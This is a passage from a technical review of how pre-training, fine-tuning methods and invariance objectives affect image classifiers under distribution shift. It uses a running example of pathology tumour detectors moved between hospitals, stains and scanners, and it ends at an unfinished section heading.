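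So a network can acquire an invariance during adaptation even if pre-training did not provide it, as long as enforcing the invariance doesn't prevent the network from learning the task. But the software here can generate every perturbation that the test will use, which it can't do for a new hospital's stain. Robustness to tiny changes in pixels also does not imply robustness to a new laboratory.

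### Averaging weights and limiting the updates

Another group of remedies keeps the fine-tuned network close to its starting point. One method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the share of the fine-tuned weights. In the stain example, an equal average of the encoder weights (3, 3) and (5, 3) is (4, 3), which halves the difference between the two stains' features. Hwang and colleagues note that WiSE-FT can improve robustness but that someone has to choose $\alpha$. The best choice for hospital B may differ from the best for hospital A, and the developers have labels only from hospital A.

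In their benchmark, the best overall results came from an equal average of four networks: the original, one fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and two fine-tuned with penalties on forgetting. One penalty discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier training, and the other discourages changes to the network's earlier outputs. The penalties also improved robustness without averaging. Neither the penalties nor the averaging uses information about stains, styles or any other domain, so these methods preserve what the encoder already does, whether or not it is invariant.

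Developers can also restrict which weights change. A linear probe leaves all the pre-trained weights fixed and trains only a new final layer, while LoRA leaves the original weight matrices fixed and trains small additions to them. Kumar and colleagues cite several studies, mostly of language models, in which updating a small part of the network gave better OOD results. Hwang and colleagues caution that such methods usually do worse than full fine-tuning on the downstream dataset. A hospital that uses the detector mostly on its own slides might reasonably prefer full fine-tuning.

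### Anchoring to the pre-trained features

In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined anchoring with an invariance objective and also tested each separately. Their fine-tuning method, DCCL, adds a contrastive loss to ordinary training on labelled images from several domains. The loss matches each image, with equal probability, to either an augmented image of the same class, possibly from another domain, or the representation from the frozen pre-trained encoder. A further term trains a small network to reconstruct the pre-trained features from the current ones, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.

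A ResNet-50 was fine-tuned on three of the four styles in OfficeHome, a collection of images of everyday objects, and tested on the fourth. The table gives results averaged over the four choices of test style.

| Addition during fine-tuning | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.6% |
| Ordinary contrastive loss between two views of one image | 68.9% |
| Same-class matches across domains, with stronger augmentation | 71.8% |
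| Anchoring to the pre-trained encoder | 72.3% |
| Reconstruction of pre-trained features | 72.0% |
| Full method | 73.5% |

The second row, the most relevant to invariance objectives, shows that the same kind of loss that works well in pre-training lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the researchers added it to fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to fine-tuning data that covers only a few domains, where augmenting images creates few connections to an unseen style. Matching images of one class across domains, which rewards a more specific invariance, raised accuracy by 1.2 points. Anchoring raised it slightly more without rewarding any particular invariance.

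The baseline of 70.6% already includes SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many points in training. Ordinary ERM scored 67.6%, so this averaging added 3 points, about as much as all of DCCL's additions together. DCCL's lead over ERM grew from 5.9 points with all the labels to 16.3 with 5% of them, perhaps because training on a small labelled set does less to preserve features that other domains need.

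Anchoring worked only if the anchor matched the starting network. DCCL scored 67.5% with a ResNet-18, but accuracy fell to 62.6% when the researchers anchored it to the features of the larger ResNet-50. The benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the network's own features rather than copying those of a stronger encoder.

### Targeted augmentation during fine-tuning

If hospital A's patches show only its own stain, developers can vary the stain artificially during fine-tuning. Qu and Xie call this targeted augmentation because it imitates a known difference between domains, unlike the generic crops used in most pre-training. Their method, Connect Later, pre-trains an encoder with generic augmentations and then fine-tunes it with targeted ones. For the lymph-node slides of Camelyon17, the targeted augmentation varies the colours of the two main dyes. For the wildlife photographs of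 iWildCam, it cuts out an animal and pastes it onto a background from another camera that has recorded the same species.

They compared the two stages separately and together. The table gives accuracy in percent for Camelyon17 and macro F1 scores for iWildCam. Macro F1 accounts for both missed animals and false identifications for each species, and weights rare and common species equally.

| Training | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | Camelyon17 ID | Camelyon17 OOD |
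|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.4 | 30.4 | 89.3 | 65.2 |
| Contrastive pre-training, ordinary fine-tuning | 46.4 | 31.2 | 92.3 | 91.4 |
| ERM with targeted augmentation | 51.4 | 36.1 | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| Contrastive pre-training, targeted fine-tuning | 51.7 | 36.9 | 98.5 | 94.9 |

On Camelyon17, pre-training and targeted augmentation each raised OOD accuracy by more than 25 points alone but by just under 30 together, so they seem largely to solve the same problem. On iWildCam, pre-training added 0.8 points with or without targeted augmentation, not much more than the uncertainty in the scores. On the astronomical task, pre-training and targeted augmentation each added about 6 points alone to ERM's 61.3% OOD accuracy, but together they raised it to 79.9%.

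On unseen Camelyon17 slides, domain-adversarial training scored 64.5% and CORAL scored 62.3%, both slightly below ERM. Varying the stain during training therefore worked far better in this comparison than penalising hospital-specific information in the representation.

Qu and Xie used Shen and colleagues' method to estimate the connectivity between groups of images, to explain why pre-training helped so much more on one task.

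| What the two groups share | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| Class only | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Domain only | 0.071 | 0.198 |
| Neither | 0.076 | 0.152 |

The theory of Shen and colleagues predicts good transfer when images that share only a class and images that share only a domain are both more connected than images that share neither. Camelyon17 meets this condition. iWildCam doesn't, because images of different species from the same camera were slightly less connected than images that differed in both species and camera. Qu and Xie think this is a likely reason for the small gain from pre-training.

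The evidence is suggestive but weak. The condition fails on iWildCam by only 0.005, in an average over 15 randomly chosen pairs of groups. The weaker condition of HaoChen and colleagues, which compares only the first and third rows, would favour the wrong dataset, because connections within a class are 1.5 times as strong as the alternative on iWildCam and only 1.05 times on Camelyon17.

The encoders' pre-training data also differed. For Camelyon17, Qu and Xie used an encoder pre-trained on the dataset's own unlabelled slides, but for iWildCam they used one pre-trained on ImageNet, which had seen no images from the wildlife cameras. This alone could account for much of the difference. When they fine-tuned a CLIP model on iWildCam instead, its OOD score was 42.8, compared with 31.2 for the ImageNet encoder, and targeted augmentation raised it to 44.2. The CLIP model was also larger and had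 a different architecture, so its lead may not come from the pre-training data alone, but the result shows that the wildlife task can benefit from some kinds of pre-training.

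## Comparisons across pre-trained models: the effects of biased and diverse data

On the wildlife task, replacing an ImageNet encoder with a CLIP model raised the OOD score by more than 11 points, but better pre-training doesn't help this much on every shift. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 that were first pre-trained on other data. Some of the pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none exceeded 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion captioned images.

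Cohen-Wang and colleagues trace the difference to two reasons why models fail under shift. First, a model may extrapolate poorly when the test data contain something absent from the adaptation data, such as hospital B's stain. Second, the adaptation data may be biased. If hospital A scans most of its tumours on one machine, for example, a detector may learn to recognise the machine and can then fail even on data that contain nothing new. Their rule of thumb is that pre-training can help with extrapolation but not with dataset bias.

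### What the starting weights can change

The argument for this rule begins with logistic regression, a linear classifier with weights $w$ that minimises

$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\big(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x}\big),$$

where each label $y$ is 1 or −1. Pre-training supplies the starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$, and gradient descent then adjusts them. Every step adds some multiple of each training input $x$, so the weights can move only in directions that the training inputs cover. Call the space of those directions $W$. The part of $w_{\text{init}}$ at right angles to $W$ never changes. Inside $W$ the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point $w^*$, and gradient descent reaches it from any start. The final weights are therefore

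$$\hat{w} = w^* + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}},$$

where the second term is the unchanged part. (The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum, which excludes data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly.)

Suppose a detector uses three features. The first describes the tissue and agrees with the label on 80% of hospital A's patches. The second identifies the scanner and agrees with the label on 90%. The third shows how tissue looks under hospital B's stain, so it is always 0 at hospital A. If the first two features err independently, their best weights are $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ and $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. The table compares two starting points, with weights in the order tissue, scanner, new stain.

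| Starting weights | Final weights | Accuracy at hospital A | Accuracy if the scanner agrees with the label on only 10% of patches | Accuracy using only the new-stain feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1.39, 2.20, 0) | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| (2, 0, 3), from pre-training | (1.39, 2.20, 3) | 90% | 10% | 100% |

Pre-training removed all weight on the scanner, but training on hospital A's patches fully restored that weight. When the scanner and the tissue indicate different labels, both detectors predict the label associated with the scanner. Only the weight on the new stain keeps its pre-trained value, because hospital A's data never include that feature.

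The theorem concerns only the starting weights, but an invariance objective can also change the features. If a frozen encoder doesn't output the scanner feature, the head can't put any weight on it. The detector then gets 80% of patches right whether or not the scanner agrees with the label, which is 10 points worse at hospital A and 70 points better when the correlation reverses. So invariance could still help under dataset bias if the encoder stays frozen. Full fine-tuning of a deep network might rebuild the scanner feature, but the theorem does not cover this case, because a deep network's loss has no single lowest point and its features change during training.

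### Artificial and real tests of the rule

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule by altering ImageNet in four ways. Two alterations created a bias. In the first, half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their class and the other half had a random tint, while every test image had a random tint. In the second, 500 of the 1,000 classes supplied 20% of the training images but 80% of the test images. The other two alterations made the test images unfamiliar. One tinted the test images but not the training images, and the other turned the test images upside down.

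They fully fine-tuned two pre-trained encoders, one of them CLIP, on each version. Effective robustness was close to zero under the two biases and substantial for the unfamiliar images. Training the head first made no difference under the biases, so protecting the pre-trained features from distortion did not stop the network from learning a misleading pattern. Very low learning rates or few epochs preserved effective robustness under the tint bias but generally lowered accuracy on both test sets.

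The one exception was that the pre-trained networks showed some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. At that level, randomly tinted images were so rare in training that handling them was almost extrapolation. There is therefore no sharp boundary between the two kinds of failure.

Real shifts mix the two, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided three shifted collections into images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet and images that could not. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet from the shifted collection and used its probabilities to estimate how much likelier each image $x$ was under one than the other:

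$$\frac{p_{\text{ImageNet}}(x)}{p_{\text{shifted}}(x)} = \frac{P(\text{ImageNet} \mid x)}{P(\text{shifted} \mid x)} \times \frac{P(\text{shifted})}{P(\text{ImageNet})}.$$

An image counted as unfamiliar if this ratio was below 0.2. For example, with equal numbers of images from both sources, a sketch with a 10% chance of coming from ImageNet has a ratio of 0.11.

| Collection | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
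|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 |

On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the 55 pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The unfamiliar images are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement. Reweighting them to match the difficulty of the familiar images shrank the gap, but it remained large. However, the familiar part of ImageNet-Sketch has only 162 images for 1,000 classes.

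ImageNetV2 supports the rule less clearly, because effective robustness was low on both parts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that its images resemble ImageNet's so closely that extrapolation was not the main problem, and that accuracy drops because more of the images are hard. This is plausible, since a person can hardly tell the two parts apart. But it also means the splitting method can label images as unfamiliar when nothing important about them is new.

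Pre-training can even make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remained highly sensitive to tennis balls, an ImageNet class that CIFAR-10 lacks. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them.

### Adapting on 64 unbiased examples

If pre-training handles extrapolation, the adaptation data can be small and narrow as long as they are unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, where the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. In the dataset, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut and then fail on blond men.

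The researchers used image-editing software to copy photographs of women with the opposite hair colour. They kept only the changes inside the hair region, so that age, face and hairstyle could not predict the label. A CLIP model fine-tuned on 64 of these images, half of them edited, had high accuracy and high effective robustness, measured by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour. The same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but their accuracy stayed much lower even with many more examples. The pre-trained model also generalised better from women to men, which fits the idea that pre-training helped it extrapolate.

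Sixty-four unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also gave a robust and accurate model, though the edited pairs worked better. But this was an easy case for CLIP because the researchers built its starting head from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so the model could already attempt the task before seeing any of the 64 images. They also chose the training settings by averaging results over many such sets, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images, which a hospital with only 64 unbiased patches could not do.

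### How a linear head restores a spurious correlation

Freezing an encoder prevents adaptation from changing its features, but the head can still rely on the wrong ones. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) measured how much of the damage under distribution shift comes from the head. They joined a handwritten digit and a small photograph into one image. In the training data, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with an aeroplane, but in the shifted data the pairing was random.

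They trained encoders on the correlated images in three ways: with labels, with self-supervised methods that reward agreement between augmented views (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL), and with auto-encoders, which learn to reconstruct their input. They then froze each encoder and trained one linear head on the correlated images and another on shifted images. The table gives accuracy at naming the photograph in shifted test images, where guessing would give 50%. The first column was calculated by subtracting the reported difference in accuracy between the two heads.

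| Encoder | Head trained on correlated images | Head trained on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Auto-encoders (average of four) | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| Self-supervised (average of three) | 51.3% | 86.1% |

With the usual head, all the encoders look equally useless. This head learns to rely on the digit instead of the photograph, because in the correlated images the digit predicts the label perfectly and is easier to read. The second head shows that the encoders trained without labels had kept most of the information about the photograph. Training with labels had discarded that information, so no new head could recover it.

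Shi and colleagues argue that methods without labels have to represent the whole input, whereas a supervised network can rely on a single feature that is enough to predict the label. The comparison gives only limited support to invariance objectives. The self-supervised encoders beat the supervised one by 35 points, but auto-encoders, which have no invariance objective, beat it by 28. All the methods used the same augmentations, so differences in augmentation do not explain the 35-point gap.

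They repeated the test on more realistic data by selecting lymph-node patches from Camelyon17 so that the hospital predicted the label during training. With heads trained on shifted data, both families of unsupervised encoders again beat the supervised one.

A developer at hospital A can't use this procedure, because it needs labelled patches from hospital B, and anyone who has those patches can train on them directly. The second head's accuracy therefore measures what information an encoder makes available, and is higher than a deployed detector would reach. The procedure also understates the main advantage of invariance, which is that an encoder that hides the scanner keeps a head trained at hospital A from relying on it. A head trained on data where the scanner doesn't predict the label learns to ignore the scanner anyway, so an encoder that reveals the scanner can score just as well.

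### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) turned head retraining into a practical remedy. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it, developers first train the whole network as usual. They then draw subsets with equal numbers from each group from a separate, group-labeled validation set, retrain only the final layer on each subset, and average the resulting layers. In the logistic-regression example, the groups would be the four combinations of scanner and diagnosis. Balancing them lowers the scanner's weight from 2.20 to 0 and leaves the tissue's weight at 1.39, so accuracy is 80% regardless of the scanner.

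For this kind of bias, the retraining data can come from hospital A, which answers part of the objection. But the hospital must know which scanner produced each slide and must have some tumour slides from every scanner. If one scanner produced all the tumour slides, as with the perfectly paired digits, no balanced subset exists. Balancing the data across hospital A's scanners also gives the head no information about hospital B's stain.

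Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested pre-training and last-layer retraining, separately and together, on FMoW, a satellite image dataset where the test images come from later years and some regions have few training images. They measured effective robustness using accuracy on the worst region. Each method helped alone, and the combination helped most. The two methods corrected mostly different images, and the combination corrected most of the images in both sets, which is good evidence that the methods repair different errors. However, the retraining used WILDS's OOD validation set, so some of its benefit may come from seeing shifted images rather than from balancing the regions.

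### Does the pre-training data matter more than the objective?

Another explanation is that robustness comes mostly from the pre-training data. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied one property of the data at a time, mostly for networks pre-trained with labels. They fine-tuned the networks on iWildCam's wildlife photographs and compared their effective robustness on photographs from new cameras.

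The number of pre-training images had the largest effect on robustness. Pre-training on 5,000 images gave about the same robustness as training from scratch, while 25,000 images, a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, gave a clear gain. Using coarser labels reduced robustness less. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 lowered it slightly, and pre-training with only five broad classes still gave a significant gain over training from scratch.

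Other changes made surprisingly little difference. Pre-training only on objects such as furniture and tools gave roughly the same effective robustness as pre-training only on animals, although the downstream task contains only animals. With the total number of images fixed, the number of classes did not matter. Drawing each broad class from a third as many subclasses had no effect either. Images of fractals helped much less than photographs, but 150,000 images from a text-to-image model worked about as well as the same number of photographs.

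Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models pre-trained on between 15 million and 400 million captioned images. These models fell on the same trend line as ordinary ImageNet encoders. A different objective and far more data could therefore raise a model's accuracy on both familiar and new cameras without adding effective robustness. This may explain CLIP's 11-point lead in Qu and Xie's experiment. These results also suggest that the benefit of more data levels off, at least on this task.

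*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang et al., 2022) is one of several studies to find that training data influence robustness more than the training method or architecture does.

These results don't show that an invariance objective is useless. CLIP's objective differs from supervised training in many ways, and its developers didn't design it to remove information about the camera. The diversity experiments varied the classes and subclasses, not the number of cameras or, in the running example, hospitals, so variety in the feature that will shift could still matter. Ramanujan and colleagues chose iWildCam because ImageNet pre-training was already known to help there. They note that on FMoW, pre-trained and untrained networks follow the same trend after fine-tuning, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a gain there when they used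 CLIP and measured accuracy on the worst region. The conclusion may depend on both the encoder and the measure.

A broader study gives less support to the view that data are enough. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 methods on eight datasets, using 168 pairs of training and test data and more than 100,000 trained models. It combined up to three kinds of shift: a spurious correlation, an uneven mix of attributes, and attribute values that never appeared in training. For instance, a detector at the hospital might face both a scanner bias and a new stain. Combined shifts usually lowered performance more than single ones, but when one shift was hard, adding easier ones tended to make little further difference.

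Jeon and colleagues tested CLIP, GPT-4o and other models pre-trained on very large collections, without any fine-tuning. The models did well on simple datasets even under shift, but much worse on complex real-world ones. Large and varied pre-training data therefore don't guarantee robustness. But because the models weren't fine-tuned, the poor results may reflect an unfamiliar task as much as a shift. These results do not contradict Ramanujan's experiments, in which every model was fine-tuned on the wildlife task.

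Simple augmentations performed best overall, ahead of methods designed for particular shifts. Two of those methods penalise differences between training environments, a form of invariance objective applied during supervised training. This agrees with Moutakanni and colleagues' finding that variety can matter more than enforced invariance, although training on augmented images with unchanged labels also rewards invariance indirectly.

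Jeon and colleagues also found that methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others. This result can be consistent with the division between extrapolation and bias, despite the apparent conflict, because a general improvement raises OOD accuracy under every shift without adding effective robustness.

### Why released models cannot isolate an invariance term

Suppose a survey finds that pathology encoders with an invariance term average 86% accuracy at hospital B and encoders without one average 80%. If the first group also learned from a hundred times as many patches, the six-point difference is the sum of two unknown effects:

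$$6 = e_{\text{data}} + e_{\text{term}}.$$

The data might account for all six points, or it might add nine while the invariance term lowers the result by three. Surveying more encoders of the same two kinds would measure the combined effect more precisely, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the data from that of the invariance term.

Real collections of pre-trained models have the same problem in a less extreme form. The 55 models in Cohen-Wang et al. differ in architecture, data and training algorithm all at once. Groups of them also share a dataset or training recipe, so they provide fewer than 55 independent comparisons. There are also almost no encoders trained without an invariance objective to use as controls, since even ordinary supervised training usually includes augmentation.

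Measuring each encoder's invariance directly would not show whether invariance improves accuracy. More pre-training data could make an encoder both more invariant and more accurate, so the two could be correlated even if invariance had no effect on accuracy.

### Subgroup separation in one encoder

Comparing attributes within one encoder avoids some of these confounds, because the architecture and pre-training data stay the same. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* to study when a model needs adaptation data from a particular subgroup. For each attribute, such as sex or the angle of an X-ray, they varied one subgroup's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, keeping the total number of examples fixed.

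Changing the training data from no examples of a subgroup to only that subgroup changed accuracy on it by 0 to 14 points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any, while a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when trained without any from that source. Neither the subgroup's share of the pre-training data, nor the model's initial accuracy on it, nor an imbalance between classes consistently predicted the effect.

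Alloula and colleagues propose that it depends on how far apart the subgroups lie in the pre-trained representation. They measure this with the total variation distance, the largest possible difference between how often two distributions produce a result in the same set. Suppose the representations of tumour patches from two scanners are at most $\varepsilon$ apart by this measure, and likewise for normal patches. The representations that a head labels "tumour" form one such set. So the head's accuracy on one scanner's tumour patches can differ by at most $\varepsilon$ from its accuracy on all tumour patches. The same is true of a second head trained on a different mix of scanners. Comparing the two heads, with accuracies $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ overall and $\mathrm{acc}_1(a)$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2(a)$ on scanner $a$, gives

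$$|\mathrm{acc}_1(a) - \mathrm{acc}_2(a)| \le 2\varepsilon + |\mathrm{acc}_1 - \mathrm{acc}_2|.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and overall accuracy differs by one point, accuracy on either scanner can change by at most five points, no matter how unbalanced the adaptation data were.

This last step works if tumour is equally common on both scanners, or if accuracy gives the two classes equal weight. Otherwise, a head that labels more patches as tumour could gain accuracy on one scanner and lose it on the other while overall accuracy stayed the same. The bound is also only a sufficient condition for transfer. According to Shen and colleagues, a head can transfer perfectly between completely separate domains, even though the bound guarantees nothing in that case.

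In practice, separation was a useful predictor of sensitivity to the mix of subgroups. The two correlated across attributes when the researchers retrained only the last layer. With full fine-tuning or training from scratch, the correlations were between 0.33 and 0.93, and the effects were up to ten times as large. Full fine-tuning left the separation roughly unchanged regardless of the mix, which Alloula and colleagues attribute to the lack of a spurious correlation in these shifts. So the result doesn't show that separation would stay low if the scanner predicted the diagnosis.

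The pattern also held for two released radiology encoders, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.95. These encoders separated X-rays less by sex and ethnicity than by view or procedure. Balancing the data by sex or ethnicity had little effect, while balancing by view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

Alloula and colleagues then came close to isolating the effect of an invariance term. They penalized the separation of subgroups during pre-training, which reduced it by about 13%. The effect of moving from 0% to 100% representation fell from about one percentage point of accuracy to roughly zero. This supports a causal link between subgroup separation and the effect of representation, but that effect was already tiny. The experiment also measured how much accuracy depended on the subgroup mix, so a model that is equally poor on both subgroups would still score well.

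### Removing directions found from noisy pairs

A further way to isolate invariance is to keep the encoder and the labelled data the same and remove a feature from the representation. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, do this with matched pairs, such as images of one bird against two backgrounds. The encoder stays frozen. For each of $k$ pairs, GRIT computes the difference between the two representations, $\delta_j = g(x_j) - g(x_j')$, and then the matrix

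$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \delta_j \delta_j^\top.$$

The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which pairs differ most. GRIT removes the first $r$ of these from every representation and then trains a head on what remains.

Suppose a representation has a tissue feature and a stain feature, and two pairs give the differences (0.1, 2) and (−0.1, 2). The tissue differences are noise, perhaps because the two images show slightly different cells. The matrix has 0.01 for tissue and 4 for stain on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so with $r = 1$, GRIT removes the stain feature and keeps the tissue feature unchanged. A common alternative is to penalise the head for giving the members of a pair different scores. This penalty is proportional to $0.01\,w_{\text{tissue}}^2 + 4\,w_{\text{stain}}^2$, so it also discourages use of the tissue feature. Noisier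 pairs increase this unwanted part of the penalty. On average, they don't change the directions that GRIT removes, although with few pairs those directions can still tilt by chance.

Bai and colleagues tested both methods on frozen CLIP features. In one task, the colour of a digit predicts its label in training but misleads at test time, and 256 pairs show the same digit in both colours. In the other, the background predicts the type of bird, and 240 pairs show the same bird against land and water. The table gives test accuracy for the digits and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with high error during training.

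| Task and training method | No pairs | Penalty on score differences | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ERM | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| Digits, GroupDRO | 30.9% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Birds, ERM | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| Birds, GroupDRO | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% |

The encoder is the same in every column, so the gains can't come from better pre-training data. Removing the misleading direction raised ERM's accuracy by 51 points on digits and 17 on birds. So invariance in a frozen representation can correct a dataset bias. Starting weights alone could not do this in the logistic-regression example. But on birds, GroupDRO without pairs beat ERM with GRIT by almost ten points. When developers know each example's group, reweighting the groups may help more than removing the feature.

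These tests were favourable in two ways. Software made the pairs, so they captured exactly the feature that would later mislead the head. The researchers also chose $r$ and the other settings using validation data that had group labels or, for the digits, came from held-out colour environments. In another digit task, which added independent noise to the pairs, GRIT had no clear advantage over the penalty when there were few pairs, but with 4,096 pairs it reached 80.0% and the penalty reached 71.4%.

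The pairs also have to cover every misleading feature. In a car classification task, both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car during training. ERM scored 20.4% on the worst group. GRIT raised this to 56.7% with 256 pairs that varied only the background, to 43.8% with 256 that varied only the object, and to 71.9% with 128 of each.

Incomplete pairs could even reduce accuracy. When the pairs varied only the background, accuracy when the object changed was 68.4%, compared with 76.0% for ERM, presumably because a head that had lost one shortcut relied more on the other. The matched scans of Henriksen and colleagues are also incomplete, since they vary the scanner but not the stain. Removing the scanner's directions from an encoder might therefore make hospital A's detector rely more on its own laboratory's stain.

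## Biomedical models trained to ignore scanners, laboratories and batches

In 2026, two groups added a short stage of invariance training between pre-training and adaptation. This changes the pathology encoder itself, whereas GRIT edits only an encoder's output. In January 2025, de Jong and colleagues had found that all ten encoders they examined strongly represented the medical centre an image came from, and the two groups wanted to fix this.

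De Jong and colleagues used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five centres. For each patch, they counted how many of its 50 nearest neighbours in an encoder's representation shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre. The ratio of the first total to the second was above 1 only for the encoder Virchow2, at 1.2. For Phikon-v2 it was 0.74, so a patch's neighbours were more likely to share its centre than its cancer type. A logistic regression on Phikon-v2's features identified the centre almost every time but the cancer type only 83% of the time. Encoders that predicted cancer type well also tended to predict the centre well, so de Jong and colleagues doubted that their accuracy on cancer type would hold at a new centre.

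### Counting the neighbours that matter

In that ratio, a neighbour with the same cancer type and the same centre adds one to both totals, although it doesn't show which similarity brought it close. PathoROB, the benchmark behind Kömen and colleagues' survey of 20 encoders, leaves such neighbours out. Its robustness index is

$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS},$$

where $SO$ is the number of neighbours with the same class but from another centre, and $OS$ is the number with another class but from the same centre. Both are totals over all the patches. An index of 1 means that tissue decides every such case, and an index of 0 means that the centre does.

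The table gives an invented example, the ten nearest neighbours of one tumour patch from hospital A under two encoders.

| Neighbour | Role in the index | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | None | 9 | 4 |
| Tumour, another hospital | SO | 0 | 4 |
| Normal, hospital A | OS | 1 | 1 |
| Normal, another hospital | None | 0 | 1 |
| Index | | 0/(0 + 1) = 0 | 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 |

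A vote among the ten neighbours gives the right answer under both encoders, and by a larger margin under the first, which has the worst possible index. The vote succeeds under the first encoder because the labelled patches include some from hospital A. If they all came from other hospitals, the vote would depend on how the encoder ranks those patches, which can't be inferred from its index of 0. A low index therefore signals possible problems at new hospitals but doesn't measure the error rate there.

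PathoROB averages the index over three collections: the Camelyon lymph-node slides, slides of oesophageal cancer, and part of The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive of tumour slides. Together they cover 28 biological classes and 34 centres.

### An unpublished recipe for ten encoders

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) applied the same fine-tuning recipe to ten encoders. It raised the index of every one, and the mean rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 gained the most, from 0.47 to 0.81, and the encoder with the highest starting index gained the least, from 0.89 to 0.92.

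The researchers work at Waiv, a company that also built one of the ten encoders. They say that the extra training needs no labels and makes the encoders less sensitive to scanners and stains, and they have released two of the retrained encoders. But *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that they do not give the loss, the training data or how they formed pairs, so other researchers can test the two released encoders but cannot repeat the training or find out which part of it matters.

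The best evidence that the invariance extends to new hospitals comes from Phikon-v2's features on the Camelyon slides. Filiot and colleagues grouped the patches automatically by similarity and measured how well the groups matched known labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. After the extra training, the match with medical centre fell from 0.46 to 0.01, while the match with tumour status rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five centres had supplied slides for that training. Three of them used the same model of scanner, and their patches had originally formed a single cloud, so much of the apparent difference between hospitals here probably came from their scanners.

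Filiot and colleagues also report a 43% gain in downstream performance. This figure matches the average fall in an encoder's total rank across three benchmarks, where lower is better, when the versions of all ten encoders from before and after the extra training are ranked together. The scores changed much less. On HEST, which tests how well a model predicts gene activity from patches, the mean correlation rose from 0.398 to 0.411. On 63 slide-level tasks from Patho-Bench, such as detecting mutations and predicting survival, the mean score rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

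On THUNDER, a benchmark of patch-level tasks, the average linear-probe score over the ten encoders was 83.2 before and 83.3 after, with six encoders improving and four getting worse. THUNDER also ranks encoders on calibration and resistance to adversarial perturbations, so an encoder's overall rank can improve even when its linear-probe score does not. UNI2-h, the strongest encoder on this benchmark, improved its rank total from 26 to 20, with nearly all of the gain coming from calibration and adversarial robustness. It lost places on linear probing, learning from few examples and outlining tissue. Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off, which is true of the overall ranking but not of every encoder on every task.

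They also asked whether a simpler correction would do. Plots of one encoder's features showed that changing the scanner mostly shifts the whole cloud of patches without changing its shape. If a scanner only adds a fixed vector, a hospital could subtract the average representation of its own patches and skip the extra training. (If hospital B sees more tumours, this would also remove part of a real difference, the problem with unequal class proportions that Zhao and colleagues analysed.)

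Filiot and colleagues doubt that such a correction is enough. They took 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners, and tested how well features from each encoder layer could be used to find the same tissue in another scan. Only the last few layers of the original encoder did this well. After the extra training, the encoder reached the same quality about eight layers earlier, and the final retrieval score rose from about 0.91 to 0.99. So the training changed more than the last layer. But this doesn't show that correcting the final features would fail, because showing that would require testing the correction on the same retrieval task.

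### How SPECTRA aligns matched patches

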